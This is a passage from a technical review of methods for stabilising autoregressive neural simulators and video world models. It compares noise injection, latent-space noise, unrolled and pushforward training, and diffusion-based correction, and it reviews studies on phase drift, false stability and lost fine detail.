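- η is the typical distance by which encoder noise moves the predicted latent state.
- κ is the square root of the average alignment penalty, and c converts it into a latent distance. c is proportional to the largest transition noise strength.
- δ is the error from encoding and decoding a true state.

In the bound, alignment errors are inside the growing sum, while the reconstruction error enters only once. This agrees with the ablation, in which removing alignment did by far the most damage. A finer version of the bound includes the decoder's sensitivity to transition noise only at the last step, which fits the small effect of that noise.

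The bound doesn't prove that encoder noise helps. Without encoder noise, η is zero, so adding noise would make the bound worse if L and κ stayed the same. Any benefit must come from the noise lowering L or κ during training, which Liao and colleagues support with the usual argument about sensitivity, not a theorem. They also caution that the ablation results are not direct consequences of the bound. Their code computes the alignment penalty as if the noise were unsmoothed, although it draws smooth noise, so the theory describes a slightly different model from the one they trained.

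### A latent transformer against MeshGraphNets

Comparisons between latent and physical-field models are harder to interpret. *Predicting Physics in Mesh-reduced Space with Temporal Attention* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports stable rollouts without training noise. Its method compresses the flow on a mesh into a latent state on a few hundred selected points, then freezes the encoder and decoder. For flow around a cylinder, the compression reduces 1,699 mesh points to 256.

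They tried three networks for prediction in this latent space: a GRU and an LSTM, which are both recurrent, and a transformer, which can use all earlier states. For comparison, they trained MeshGraphNets with and without input-space noise. The table gives the relative squared error in horizontal velocity.

| Model | Cylinder, 400 steps | Supersonic wedge, 40 steps | Blood vessel, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
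| MeshGraphNets without noise | 0.098 | 0.0041 | 3.12 |
| MeshGraphNets with noise | 0.025 | 0.0017 | 0.057 |
| Latent GRU | 0.114 | 0.0013 | 0.0082 |
| Latent LSTM | 0.124 | 0.0016 | 0.0084 |
| Latent transformer | 0.0049 | 0.00095 | 0.0073 |

The first two rows are a fair test of input-space noise, which helped in all three systems. It cut the error in the blood vessel by a factor of 55, but on the short wedge rollouts it raised the pressure error from 0.00024 to 0.00040.

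The cylinder results show that latent space alone does not produce stability. The GRU, LSTM and transformer all used the same latent space, but only the transformer had a lower error than MeshGraphNets with noise. The errors of the GRU and LSTM were more than four times that of MeshGraphNets. Han and colleagues attribute the transformer's success to its access to the whole history, and they found that its attention follows the rhythm of the vortices behind the cylinder.

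In the blood vessel, all three latent models had about a seventh of the error of MeshGraphNets with noise, so something they share must have helped. It could be the latent space, but it could also be the training method. The latent models were trained on whole sequences, running on their own predictions, while MeshGraphNets was trained on single steps. The latent models were also larger. On the cylinder, the transformer had 14.1 million parameters, plus 1.2 million for the encoder and decoder, compared with 2.2 million for MeshGraphNets.

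"Stable without training noise" therefore accurately describes the latent transformer, but its stability isn't evidence that latent models in general can do without noise. Han and colleagues replaced noise with another remedy for distribution shift. They also didn't add noise to any of the latent models, so it's unknown whether the GRU and LSTM would have matched the transformer with it.

### What compression alone does

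Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of compression in *Lost in Latent Space*. They trained transformers to predict either the physical fields or latent states at three compression rates. The ordinary predicting networks in this comparison were trained without noise, and the optimiser, batch size and number of training steps were the same in both spaces. The table gives late rollout errors divided by the spread of the true field, so predicting the average everywhere would score about 1.

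| Space | Euler flow, steps 61–100 | Heat convection, steps 61–180 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fields | 1.102 | 0.918 |
| Latent, lowest compression (80× and 64×) | 0.500 | 0.968 |
| Latent, medium compression (320× and 256×) | 0.476 | 0.945 |
| Latent, highest compression (1,280× and 1,024×) | 0.592 | 0.903 |

Compression roughly halved the late error on the Euler flow, but on convection it changed the error by between −2% and +5%, which is too little to count as a remedy. Convection was also the harder test of stability, because its rollouts take about 45 predictions of four states each, while Euler rollouts take only seven.

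The Euler result probably has much to do with fine detail. Late in the rollout, the physical-field model had an error of 2.67 in the fine-scale power spectrum, compared with 0.25 for the latent model at the lowest compression. When an encoder discards fine detail, errors there have little chance to grow. Input-space noise tends to damp the same small scales, so a physical-field model trained with noise might close much of the gap, but Rozet and colleagues didn't test one.

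The physical-field network cuts the grid into patches of 16 × 16 points, whereas a deep convolutional encoder prepares the latent states. This encoder might explain the latent model's advantage. Size and computing time can't, because the physical-field network has about four times as many parameters as the latent one and took about 160 GPU-days to train on the Euler flow, compared with 56 for the latent network and its autoencoder together.

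Replacing the ordinary latent networks with diffusion models had a more reliable effect than compression. In the same latent spaces, the diffusion models had lower late errors on both systems, at 0.37 to 0.40 on the Euler flow and 0.67 to 0.70 on convection. Their errors hardly depended on the compression rate, even though the highest rate made reconstructions several times worse.

Reconstruction error is a small part of rollout error in video models as well. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), encoding and decoding the recorded frames gave a mean squared pixel error of at most 0.00043, while the world models built on the same autoencoders had errors of at least 0.011. More accurate reconstruction would therefore remove less than 4% of that error. The error depends more on how predictable the latent states are and how the predicting network responds to its own errors.

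A smoother latent space does not guarantee easier prediction either. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) tests several penalties on the shape of the latent space in a system where substances drift, spread and react. Three penalties often made stable latent dynamics harder to learn and long rollouts worse. A fourth method, which keeps the columns of a weight matrix orthonormal, gave similar or slightly better rollouts.

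A result from a drone simulator also favours latent models. *SkyJEPA* (2026) measures the gap between a model's error in a rollout and its error when given true past states. The gap was much smaller for a latent model than for one that predicts the drone's physical state directly. This measure separates compounding error from ordinary inaccuracy, but the gap can also be small because the model is inaccurate even with true past states. The result concerns the choice of space, and a physical-state model with well-tuned noise might also have a smaller gap.

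### The arguments for each space

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-space noise has a physical size that an engineer can check. | Choi and Macedo set the noise for their dam simulators from the spread of real velocities. | The best strength for mesh simulators still ranged from about 1 to 32 times the one-step error. |
| Input-space noise imitates the errors of a simulator that feeds back physical fields. | It cut MeshGraphNets' error in horizontal velocity on all three systems of Han and colleagues. | It made the shorter wave rollouts of Huang and Greenberg less accurate. |
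| Input-space noise also trains the encoder to tolerate imperfect fields. | Bishop's penalty acts on the whole chain, including the encoder. | If the encoder learns to filter out the noise, the predicting network may stay as sensitive as before. |
| Latent-state noise covers errors that noise on the fields cannot reach. | Removing encoder noise made VAMO worse in all four tests of Liao and colleagues. | Both noises together did harm without alignment, and nobody has tested VAMO with noise on the fields. |
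| Latent-state noise costs less one-step accuracy. | One-step error in the Latent Generative Solver fell from 6.5% to 6.0% as the noise grew. | That study had one training run per strength, and VAMO was sometimes less accurate than direct models early on. |
| Latent-state noise is cheap with a frozen encoder, because the latent states can be saved once and disturbed afresh each time. | Rozet and colleagues saved all their latent states before training the predicting networks. | The saving disappears if the encoder is still training. |
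| Latent models are more stable in the first place, so they need less noise. | Compression halved the late error on the Euler flow of Rozet and colleagues. | It made almost no difference on convection, and FNO-AE diverged on several flows. |

The first two arguments for input-space noise are strong for a simulator that feeds back physical fields, because its errors occur in those fields. For a simulator that stays in latent space, the fourth argument matters most. It is particularly strong for a latent state as large as VAMO's, because small changes to 4,096 field values can move the 65,536-dimensional latent state in at most 4,096 independent directions. An encoder that compresses the field can pass noise into every latent direction, but the noise is usually much stronger in some directions than in others.

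The last argument in the table is the weakest because it assumes stability is a property of the space. In the experiments above, stability depended more on the predicting network, the loss and the training method.

### A matched experiment

A fair test would keep the model fixed and change only the noise:

1. Train an encoder and decoder on clean fields, freeze them, and rescale every latent component to unit variance.
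2. Train the same predicting network in four versions: without noise, with Gaussian noise on the field before encoding, with equal independent noise on every latent component, and with latent noise that has the same covariance as the encoded field noise. The target is always the clean encoding of the true next field.
3. Match the physical size of the noise. To do this, decode the latent states with and without noise and measure the typical difference between the two fields.
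4. Try the same five strengths for each kind of noise, at equal decoded sizes, and give each the same budget for tuning the learning rate and weight decay.
5. Choose strengths and checkpoints by decoded rollout error on validation trajectories.
6. Retrain the noiseless version and the best version of each kind with ten new seeds, and test them on unused trajectories. Do the same at one common decoded size.
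7. Run every trained network in two ways, once staying in latent space and once decoding and re-encoding after every step.

Matching field noise to latent noise by its size before encoding would be unfair, because the encoder removes part of it. Suppose field noise of 0.05 changes the decoded field by 0.01, while latent noise of 0.1 changes it by 0.04. For small noise, the change is proportional to the noise size, so latent noise of 0.025 is the right match. Recording the size in latent units is also useful, since the decoder may be insensitive to noise in some latent directions.

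The fourth version is included because, with a frozen encoder, noise on the field is equivalent to latent noise with a particular distribution. If the second and fourth versions perform equally well, only the noise's distribution when it reaches the predicting network matters, not where it was added. An engineer could then add noise wherever is more convenient and adjust its distribution. If they differ, the encoder must be distorting the noise in ways that the noise's covariance doesn't capture.

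Step 7 needs no retraining and tests the explanation directly. Independent latent noise should have its largest advantage when the rollout stays in latent space, where errors can point in any latent direction. When the simulator decodes and re-encodes at every step, the encoder filters the errors, so field noise should do relatively better. If the same noise wins by the same margin in both kinds of rollout, that would count against the explanation.

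Ten seeds are worth running because results vary widely between seeds. With the 32% variation in the plate simulations of Bazzi and colleagues, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 26% with three seeds and 14% with ten. The smallest detectable difference would therefore be about 50% with three seeds and about 30% with ten.

The test should cover at least two systems and two encoders. The incompressible flows at viscosities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ are good candidates, since hidden-feature noise helped with one and hurt with the other. The test needs more than one encoder because the value of noise can depend on the encoder, as Hu and colleagues found for noise on past frames.

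Strong noise could teach the network to ignore part of its input, so if the simulator takes actions, the experiment also needs to test whether it uses them. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* replaces the actions with those from another clip. In the models with equally accurate autoencoders, this roughly doubled the pixel error on familiar scenes, which confirmed that they were using the actions. On unfamiliar scenes, the error rose by only 21 to 26%.

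A second round could train the encoder together with the predicting network, with and without a loss on the latent state. Either kind of noise could then become ineffective, because the encoder can filter out field noise and can enlarge the latent state so that latent noise is small by comparison. This round would also test alignment without noise, a combination missing from the VAMO study.

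## Noise compared with training on the model's own predictions

Gaussian noise only roughly approximates the errors of a real rollout. A simulator that blurs vortices tends to blur them at every step, and its errors at neighbouring grid points tend to be similar. Independent noise averages to zero and has no spatial pattern. Suppose a model's error forms a smooth pattern over 4,096 grid values, with a typical size of 0.01 at each. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has the same overall size, but its component along that pattern is typically 64 times smaller. Training the model on its own predictions instead exposes it to the real errors.

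Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Forcing*, measured how repeatable such errors are in video diffusion models. They gave a model the same half-noisy frames with two histories, one clean and one generated by the model that had begun to drift, and took the difference between the two outputs. They repeated the test with new random noise, and about 95% of the squared difference was the same every time. The error therefore depends mostly on the history, and a network can learn to predict it. The measurement doesn't show that the error is the same from one video to another.

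The objection is weaker if noise works mainly by making the model less sensitive. Wikner and colleagues got almost the same forecasts from a deterministic penalty as from real noise, so the noise in their reservoir computers didn't have to resemble rollout errors. A model that damps every small disturbance also damps the systematic ones. But damping doesn't reduce the new error the model makes at each step, and systematic errors add up faster than random ones.

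### Unrolled training and the pushforward method

In its full form, unrolled training works like this:

1. Start from a true state and predict the next one.
2. Use the prediction as the next input, and continue for n steps.
3. Compare every prediction with the recorded state at that time, and add up the squared errors.
4. Pass gradients back through the whole chain, so that the update to the weights takes account of how early predictions affect later ones.

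*Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling, 2022) introduced a version that needs less computation, called the pushforward method. The model predicts one step from a true state, then predicts another step with the first prediction as a fixed input. The training loss is the error of the second prediction plus an ordinary one-step loss. The second prediction has to match the true state, so this is target correction with the model's actual error in place of the noise. Data as Demonstrator used the same idea, but stored the model's predictions instead of computing new ones at each update.

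Brandstetter and colleagues found it important to stop the gradient after the first prediction, although they weren't sure why. They suggested that the model might otherwise learn to make its first error too small to be useful for training.

Stopping the gradient also discards information about how errors grow. Suppose an error of 0.01 doubles at each step in one direction and halves in another. After three steps it is 0.08 in the first direction and 0.00125 in the second, so the first contributes about 4,100 times as much to the squared error. Training with full gradients can reduce the first kind of error at the step that produces it, whereas the pushforward method only teaches the model to correct whichever error it receives.

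Full gradients, however, can explode over long rollouts. If a model stretches small differences by a factor of 1.2 per step, passing a gradient back through 50 steps multiplies it by about 9,100. List and colleagues point out that a network can behave chaotically early in training even if the real system is not chaotic. Cutting the gradients between steps prevents the explosion, but the computed gradient then approximates the true one less well as the rollout gets longer.

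The same choice exists in latent space. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added unrolled training to LeWorldModel, the latent model for robot control described earlier. Gradients pass through every predicted latent state but not through the encoded true states that serve as targets. The new version averaged 96% success on four control tasks, compared with 86% for the original. It also starts its search for actions from a better guess, so unrolling may account for only part of the gain.

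### What the methods cost

A backward pass through a network takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. On that assumption, the costs for one starting state, relative to training with noise, are:

| Method | Computation | Memory for gradients | Predictions in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pushforward, 2 steps | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pushforward, 8 steps | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrolled, 8 steps | 8 | 8 | 8 |

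The pushforward rows leave out the extra one-step loss. Unrolled training takes eight times as much compute, but this is less wasteful than it seems because it also learns from eight predictions. Memory is often a tighter limit than compute. Pushforward and unrolled training both need recorded sequences, whereas noise needs only pairs of successive states.

*Benchmarking Autoregressive Conditional Diffusion Models for Turbulent Flow Simulation*, by Kohl, Chen and Thuerey, gives measured costs. To unroll a U-Net to a length of 8 in the same memory, they had to cut the batch size from 64 to 16, and each pass through the data took about 2.3 times as long. (They count ordinary one-step training as a length of 2, so a length of 8 appears to mean seven predictions.)

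### What the gradients add

List and colleagues compared one-step training, unrolled training with full gradients, and unrolled training without gradients between steps. This separates the benefit of training on realistic inputs from the benefit of long-term gradients. Full gradients gave the most accurate models, but models unrolled without gradients between steps were nearly as accurate, and this pattern held across several physical systems and network designs. Most of the benefit of unrolling therefore seems to come from the realistic inputs.

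List and colleagues found that a network trained to correct a conventional solver, without gradients through the solver, could be much more accurate than a network trained with full gradients to replace the solver. This result matters most to engineers who combine a network with a conventional solver, because few existing solvers can pass gradients.

Results can also depend on which predictions enter the loss. In *Towards Learned Simulators for Cell Migration*, Minartz, Poels and Menkovski (2022) trained a model of a cell that moves past a series of pillars, going left or right at random. They compared one-step training, a pushforward method with a loss only on the final step, and unrolled training with a loss on every step. The table shows where the cell ended up.

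| Simulator | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| Pushforward | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| Loss on every step | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| Conventional simulation | 23% | 50% | 27% |

The states in this model are discrete, so gradients passed back only one step in both unrolled versions, and the difference must come from the loss. Each pushforward simulation may have looked plausible on its own, but the method got the probabilities of the outcomes wrong. A loss on every step is therefore the safer choice for a simulator that has to reproduce a range of outcomes. Minartz and colleagues did not test noise.

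### A test in which noise did worse than nothing

Brandstetter and colleagues compared their pushforward method with Gaussian noise on a one-dimensional equation whose solutions form shock waves. They trained otherwise identical models with the pushforward method, with noise of 0.01, and with neither, then measured how long each rollout stayed within a 10% error. The pushforward models stayed within that limit far longer than the others, and the models trained with noise did worse than those trained with neither.

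This result is real evidence against noise, but its scope is narrow. The researchers tested only one noise strength. They also observed that noise made the rollouts more stable but less accurate, and their measure counts a stable rollout with an 11% error as a failure. Their models also predict several time steps at once, so they feed back fewer predictions and need less protection against compounding errors.

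Testing only one noise strength can wrongly suggest that noise makes a simulator less accurate. In tests by Kohl and colleagues on slices of three-dimensional turbulence, a one-step U-Net had a mean squared error of 0.26 without noise. Noise of 0.001 raised the error to 0.36, while noise of 0.01 lowered it to 0.031.

### One network, several training methods

Kohl and colleagues also provide the fairest comparison between noise and unrolling, because they tuned both and used the same U-Net for both. The noise-trained version learns to predict the true next state from inputs with noise of 0.01 added. The unrolled version is trained on its own predictions over 8 steps, with gradients passed through all of them. The diffusion model uses almost the same network. The table gives mean squared errors over rollouts of 60 steps, or 100 for turbulence.

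| Test | One-step | Noise | Unrolled | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake behind a cylinder, low Reynolds number (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Wake, high Reynolds number (× 10⁻⁵) | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Near-sonic flow, speeds below the training range (× 10⁻³) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Near-sonic flow, speeds in a gap in the training range (× 10⁻³) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Turbulence slices (× 10⁻²) | 26 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

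Noise and unrolling each did better on some tests, and most differences between them are smaller than the spread across test sequences and training runs. Unrolling had its clearest advantage on the wake at high Reynolds numbers, a regular, repeating flow. On turbulence, noise had the lower squared error, but unrolling did better on a measure that compares the shapes of flow structures (0.24 against 0.45, where lower is better). Squared error favours blurred predictions when the exact position of a vortex is uncertain, so the second measure should carry some weight.

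The length of the training rollout needs tuning, just as noise does. On turbulence, the error was 0.037 at a length of 4, 0.045 at 8 and 0.13 at 16. Early in training, a long rollout strays so far from the recording that the recorded state is no longer a useful target. Starting from a trained one-step model largely solved this problem, with errors of 0.026 at a length of 8 and 0.029 at 16, but it raised the error at a length of 4 to 0.057. With only two training runs per setting, the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

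Kohl and colleagues then ran their most stable models for 200,000 steps. On the wake, every model remained stable. On the near-sonic flow, all three unrolled models and all three diffusion models remained stable, but one of the three noise-trained models settled into a steady flow without vortices within the first few thousand steps. One failure among three is weak evidence of a difference. Rollout length in training had a more consistent effect. Lengths of 8 or more gave stable models, while shorter ones did not at the standard batch sizes.

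At inference, the noise-trained and unrolled networks each take 9.4 seconds for 1,000 steps. The diffusion model takes 194 seconds with 20 denoising steps and 973 seconds with 100. The extra time is easiest to justify when the user needs many possible outcomes from one starting state.

### PDE-Refiner

Noise can also help a network to predict fine detail. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.001 contributes a millionth as much to the squared error as a wave with an amplitude of 1, so a one-step loss gives the network little reason to get the ripple right. In a long rollout, the neglected ripples can grow and affect the larger waves. PDE-Refiner, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this problem as follows:

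1. The network makes an ordinary prediction of the next state.
2. Random noise covers the components of the prediction that are weaker than the noise.
3. The same network removes the noise, using the previous state as a guide, and in doing so has to rebuild those components.
4. The process repeats with weaker noise each time, so that later rounds restore weaker components.

PDE-Refiner trains the network on either the first prediction or one of the denoising rounds, chosen at random for each example. It adds noise to the state being predicted and leaves the previous state clean. It therefore reduces the error that each step adds in fine detail, whereas the methods in earlier sections prepare the network for wrong inputs.

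Kohl and colleagues rebuilt PDE-Refiner around their own U-Net, with four refinement rounds and a final noise variance of 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ for turbulence. Their version clearly beat the one-step U-Net on a wake with a changing Reynolds number. On the near-sonic flow, its errors were 0.0054 and 0.0071, about two to three times those of the one-step network, and on turbulence some of its rollouts diverged. The results depended heavily on the number of rounds and the final noise strength. This is evidence that the method is hard to transfer, but a reimplementation is not a decisive test of the original. Their version took 61 seconds per 1,000 steps, over six times as long as a plain U-Net.

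### Self Forcing and AR Forcing

Video generation makes unrolled training harder because a prompt or starting frame allows many good continuations, and an excellent video can differ from the recorded one in every frame. Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore has the model generate a video from its own earlier frames and trains it to match the distribution of good videos rather than a single recording. This requires an additional objective, such as one that uses a second network to distinguish generated videos from real ones. Each update also requires generating a sequence of frames, which takes far more compute than adding noise to the context.

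*AR Forcing* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary diffusion loss. Its model predicts what a robot's camera will see from four past frames and the planned movement. At each training step, the model denoises a noisy copy of the true next frame, and the result enters the context for the next step, with the gradient stopped. These contexts contain smaller errors than those in a real rollout, because a lightly noised copy of the true frame still shows most of what the model has to predict.

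This made training 7.67 times slower. The table compares AR Forcing with the same model trained on true context for the same number of updates. It shows the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures picture quality (lower is better).

| Dataset | True context, 1 s | AR Forcing, 1 s | True context, 16 s | AR Forcing, 16 s | AR Forcing with 4-frame rollouts, 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 54.8 | 45.8 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 78.0 |
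| TartanDrive | 50.1 | 47.0 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| SCAND | 92.8 | 80.7 | 101.2 | 104.8 | 134.7 |
| HuRoN | 71.3 | 55.7 | 84.2 | 99.6 | 145.0 |

AR Forcing improved the pictures on all four datasets after one second, but on only two after 16 seconds. Its standard training rollouts had 16 frames and covered four seconds, so the longest test was four times as long. Training rollouts of only four frames gave worse pictures after 16 seconds than no rollouts. The model uses four context frames, so a four-frame rollout ends before the context consists entirely of predictions. A training rollout should therefore be longer than the model's input history.

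Yang and colleagues also tested Self Forcing on planned routes. After 16 seconds, the average path error on SCAND was 30.1 for Self Forcing, 24.6 for training on true context and 18.4 for AR Forcing. AR Forcing also beat Self Forcing on the other three datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that matching a distribution of videos encourages realistic pictures without teaching the model enough about the effect of each action. They did not test Gaussian noise on the context, which would have added almost no computation to training.

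### Clean Forcing

Wang and colleagues leave the original video model unchanged and train a small correction to it:

1. Generate a long video piece by piece, so that it drifts. For a clean history, use a real clip or a five-second clip that the model generates all at once, which doesn't drift.
2. Take a piece of the drifting video, add noise, and let the original model denoise it with the clean history as context. The output is the target.
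3. Train the correction so that the model gives the same output with the drifted history.
4. Generate new videos with the correction switched on, add them to the training data and continue training. An extra loss penalises the error that each prediction causes in the next piece.

The correction has 5.9 million weights, 0.4% as many as the model, and training takes about a day on one GPU. An engineer can then merge it into the model, so it adds no cost in use. To measure drift over 50 seconds, Wang and colleagues took a picture-quality score for the first fifth of each video and subtracted the score for the whole video. The averages over 128 prompts, with standard errors, were:

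| Model | Drift |
|---|---|
| Original model, adapted to generate piece by piece | 11.3 ± 0.8 |
| Same model, with noise on past frames in use | 12.1 ± 0.8 |
| Clean Forcing, generated clips only | 1.7 ± 0.4 |
| Clean Forcing, with 40 real clips | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Self Forcing | 1.1 ± 0.4 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 1.0 ± 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues added the noise in the second row only during generation, so that row does not test training with noise. The noise raised the quality score for the whole video from 44.8 to 49.1, but the drift measure does not show this gain because the opening frames improved by about as much.

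Two other rows are more informative about noise in training. The researchers briefly adapted the original model with diffusion forcing, using only about 300 generated clips, and it still drifted badly. SkyReels-V2, which was trained with diffusion forcing at large scale, drifted no more than Self Forcing. Noise on past frames can therefore be part of a very stable video model, but brief training with it may not be enough. Clean Forcing's advantage is that it repairs an existing model with little compute, but no experiment has yet compared it with noise training using the same data and amount of compute.

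### Choosing and combining the methods

Noise is the better starting point for most simulators. It needs little extra computation or memory, and in the comparison by Kohl and colleagues it came close to unrolling in accuracy. It is also the only one of the three methods that works when the data consist of separate pairs of states. But it works poorly for discrete states, such as those of the cell model, because adding a small Gaussian disturbance to one doesn't produce another valid state.

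Training on the model's own predictions is worthwhile when a well-tuned noise strength still leaves errors that repeat across rollouts. An engineer can check for these by averaging the prediction errors over many rollouts. Random errors mostly cancel in the average, so any clear pattern that remains is one that independent noise reproduces poorly. Full gradients are most useful when there is enough memory to compute them and the training rollout is short enough for the prediction to stay close to the recording. Otherwise, stopping the gradient keeps most of the benefit.

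The methods also work together. *BubbleML* (2023), a set of benchmarks based on simulations of boiling, chooses between them at random for each training update. The probability of choosing the pushforward method equals the fraction of training completed, and the other updates use Gaussian noise. Using the pushforward method for every update failed, probably because an untrained model's predictions are too poor to learn from.

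Another option is to train on single steps first and on rollouts afterwards. Zhou, Yousefpour and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACE* for collapsing columns of grains. Their simulator's position errors in long rollouts were 31% to 62% lower than those of two earlier graph networks, including the 2020 particle design. But the simulator also has a new memory for the contacts between grains, so the improvement doesn't show how much the rollout training helped. The turbulence results of Kohl and colleagues are better evidence for this order, because starting from a trained one-step model made long training rollouts usable.

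It is therefore sensible to tune the noise in one-step training, then fine-tune on rollouts longer than the input history, with a loss on every step. The best noise strength may be lower in the second phase, because the model's own errors already disturb its inputs. In the heat simulator of Würth and colleagues, which was trained on its own predictions throughout, noise improved reliability only modestly. Comparing the second phase with more one-step training with noise, for the same computing time, would show whether it is worthwhile.

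## Failures that noise does not fix and tests that reveal them

Noise mainly stops small errors from growing. A rollout can still run slightly too fast, return to behaviour seen in training when the real system does something else, lose fine detail, or be decoded poorly. A single error curve can look much the same in all these cases, so an engineer needs a separate test for each.

### Phase drift

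Fluid flowing past a cylinder sheds vortices in a regular rhythm. In *Autoregressive rollout error in latent-space reduced-order models of bluff-body wakes*, Samanta and Behera (2026) trained latent simulators on such flows and found that almost all of the rollout error was a timing error. An encoder compressed each snapshot from 24,576 values to four or eight latent numbers, and an LSTM with ordinary one-step training predicted the next latent state from the previous 20.

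Each latent number oscillates at the rhythm of the vortices. One can therefore write its true value, measured from its mean, as A·cos θ and its predicted value as Â·cos θ̂, where A is the amplitude and θ is the phase, or position within the cycle. A Hilbert transform, a standard operation in signal processing, gives both quantities at every moment. The error then splits into two parts, plus a negligible interaction between them:

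- amplitude error: (Â − A)·cos θ
- phase error: A·(cos θ̂ − cos θ)

In four representative runs, phase error accounted for 97–98% of the error's variance and amplitude error for 2.0–2.3%. The predicted amplitude was typically within 0.14% of the true one. The phase drifted steadily throughout the rollout and ended 0.02 to 0.03 radians off, or at most about 1/200 of a cycle.

Noise didn't remove the drift when Samanta and Behera added it to their LSTM's inputs, which are latent states. They trained ten networks at each of four noise levels, including zero. At every level, the final error was on average six to eight times the initial one, and noise if anything made the drift faster. They tested no noise above the level where the one-step error began to rise. In the bending-beam sweep, the best noise level raised the one-step error by half, so stronger noise might still have helped their LSTM.

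Noise injection may not fix phase errors. A network trained with noise learns to remove only errors that are detectable from its input, and a flow with a slightly wrong phase looks like a valid flow at a slightly different time.

Samanta and Behera instead correct the finished rollout:

1. Compare the rollout with the true flow for the first 150 steps, or about eight cycles.
2. Fit a straight line to the phase error of each latent number. Its slope is the drift rate.
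3. Subtract the accumulated drift from the predicted phase at every step, and leave the amplitude unchanged.

Averaged over training runs, the correction removed 41–71% of the later latent error, depending on the flow. It removed 74–80% in networks where the line fitted well (R² above 0.3). When the comparison used only 25 steps, the correction more than tripled the error, but the line's poor fit was a warning sign.

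Copying the last cycle forward is simpler than the phase correction, and on the square cylinder it reduced the error of the decoded field slightly more (13.6% against 11.6%). But it fails when the cycles differ. With an inflow that slowly varied by 5%, copying made the latent error 31 times larger, while the phase correction roughly halved it. All these flows were two-dimensional with a clear rhythm. At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the simulated wake had no clear rhythm and the method failed.

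When phase drifts, choosing the noise strength by squared rollout error can also favour noise strong enough to damp the oscillation. An oscillation a sixth of a cycle out of phase has the same squared error as a flat line at the average, and with a larger shift the flat line scores better. Plotting amplitude and phase separately avoids this mistake. One-step error does not help, because 40 networks with almost identical one-step errors drifted by very different amounts.

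### False stability

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the recurrent latent model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah, and compared it with a model that directly predicts the joint positions and velocities of a similar cheetah. When started from unfamiliar states, the direct model became visibly unstable. The latent rollouts moved back towards familiar regions and looked normal, even though the simulated robot behaved differently when given the same actions.

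Ensemble disagreement, the usual warning signal, failed too. Berger and colleagues trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to its normal level, while the error in body positions kept growing over the 50 steps.

The model also systematically overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions coincide with successful behaviour, so a rollout drawn towards them looks more successful than it should. An agent trained inside such a model may learn actions that don't work in the real environment.

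The test is to replay the actions from a latent rollout in the real environment, from the same starting state, and compare positions and rewards at every step. Comparing positions requires decoding them from the latent state, which adds some error. The evidence that familiar regions attract rollouts is weaker than the evidence on rewards. It comes from two-dimensional projections of the best run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe it as observations rather than definitive findings.

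They didn't test added noise, but it could plausibly make this failure worse. Noise with a clean target teaches a model to return to the training states, which is the correct response to a small prediction error but wrong if the system has actually left those states. Recording more data in unfamiliar situations is a more direct remedy. Frequent new observations also help, and when the model received them, its reward predictions were accurate.

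A rollout can stay bounded and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that always outputs the average state never diverges. If L is below 1, the error recursion guarantees only that the error stays below ε/(1 − L). With L = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 1, which on rescaled data is as large as the system's normal variation. In an example from Parthipan and colleagues, rollouts of the chaotic Lorenz system stayed bounded but missed the true path between steps 20 and 30, although a model that predicted those times directly could follow it.

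Noise can sometimes prevent false stability, in which a network trained on a chaotic system settles into a constant or repeating state. *Stability analysis of chaotic systems from data*, a 2022 study of echo state networks, reports this failure. With long training recordings, it happened to one network in ten at 0.05% noise, two in ten at 0.5%, and none at 5% or 10%. With shorter recordings, none failed at the two lower noise levels. These numbers are too small to establish a trend.

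### Lost fine detail

An energy spectrum shows how much of a field's energy lies at each scale. Computing one involves applying a Fourier transform to the field, squaring the amplitudes and adding up the squares in bands of wavenumber, the number of waves that fit across the domain. Dividing the predicted energy in each band by the true energy, at several times in the rollout, gives a ratio that is below 1 where the model has damped that scale and above 1 where it has added false detail. Values closer to 1 are better, as *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (2026) stresses for its measure of fine-scale energy.

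*Tadpole* (2026) points out that ordinary error measures can miss this damping. If a model loses all the ripples that carry 0.01% of a flow's energy, the relative error from this loss is only 1%, but the ratio in their band falls to 0.

Independent noise affects fine detail most. *Lazy Diffusion* (2025) shows that this imbalance can be extreme in diffusion models. If the energy of each wave falls with the cube of its wavenumber, the signal-to-noise ratio is a million times lower at wavenumber 100 than at wavenumber 1. If the fine-scale ratio drops as training noise increases, the obvious remedy is to use weaker noise.

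If the ratio is just as low without noise, changing the noise probably won't help. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* finds that fine-scale rollout error comes from the fine-scale part of the one-step error, not from stronger amplification at small scales. A loss on the spectrum addresses that error more directly. *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* adds such a loss during fine-tuning, which compares the energy in the finest bands with the true values.

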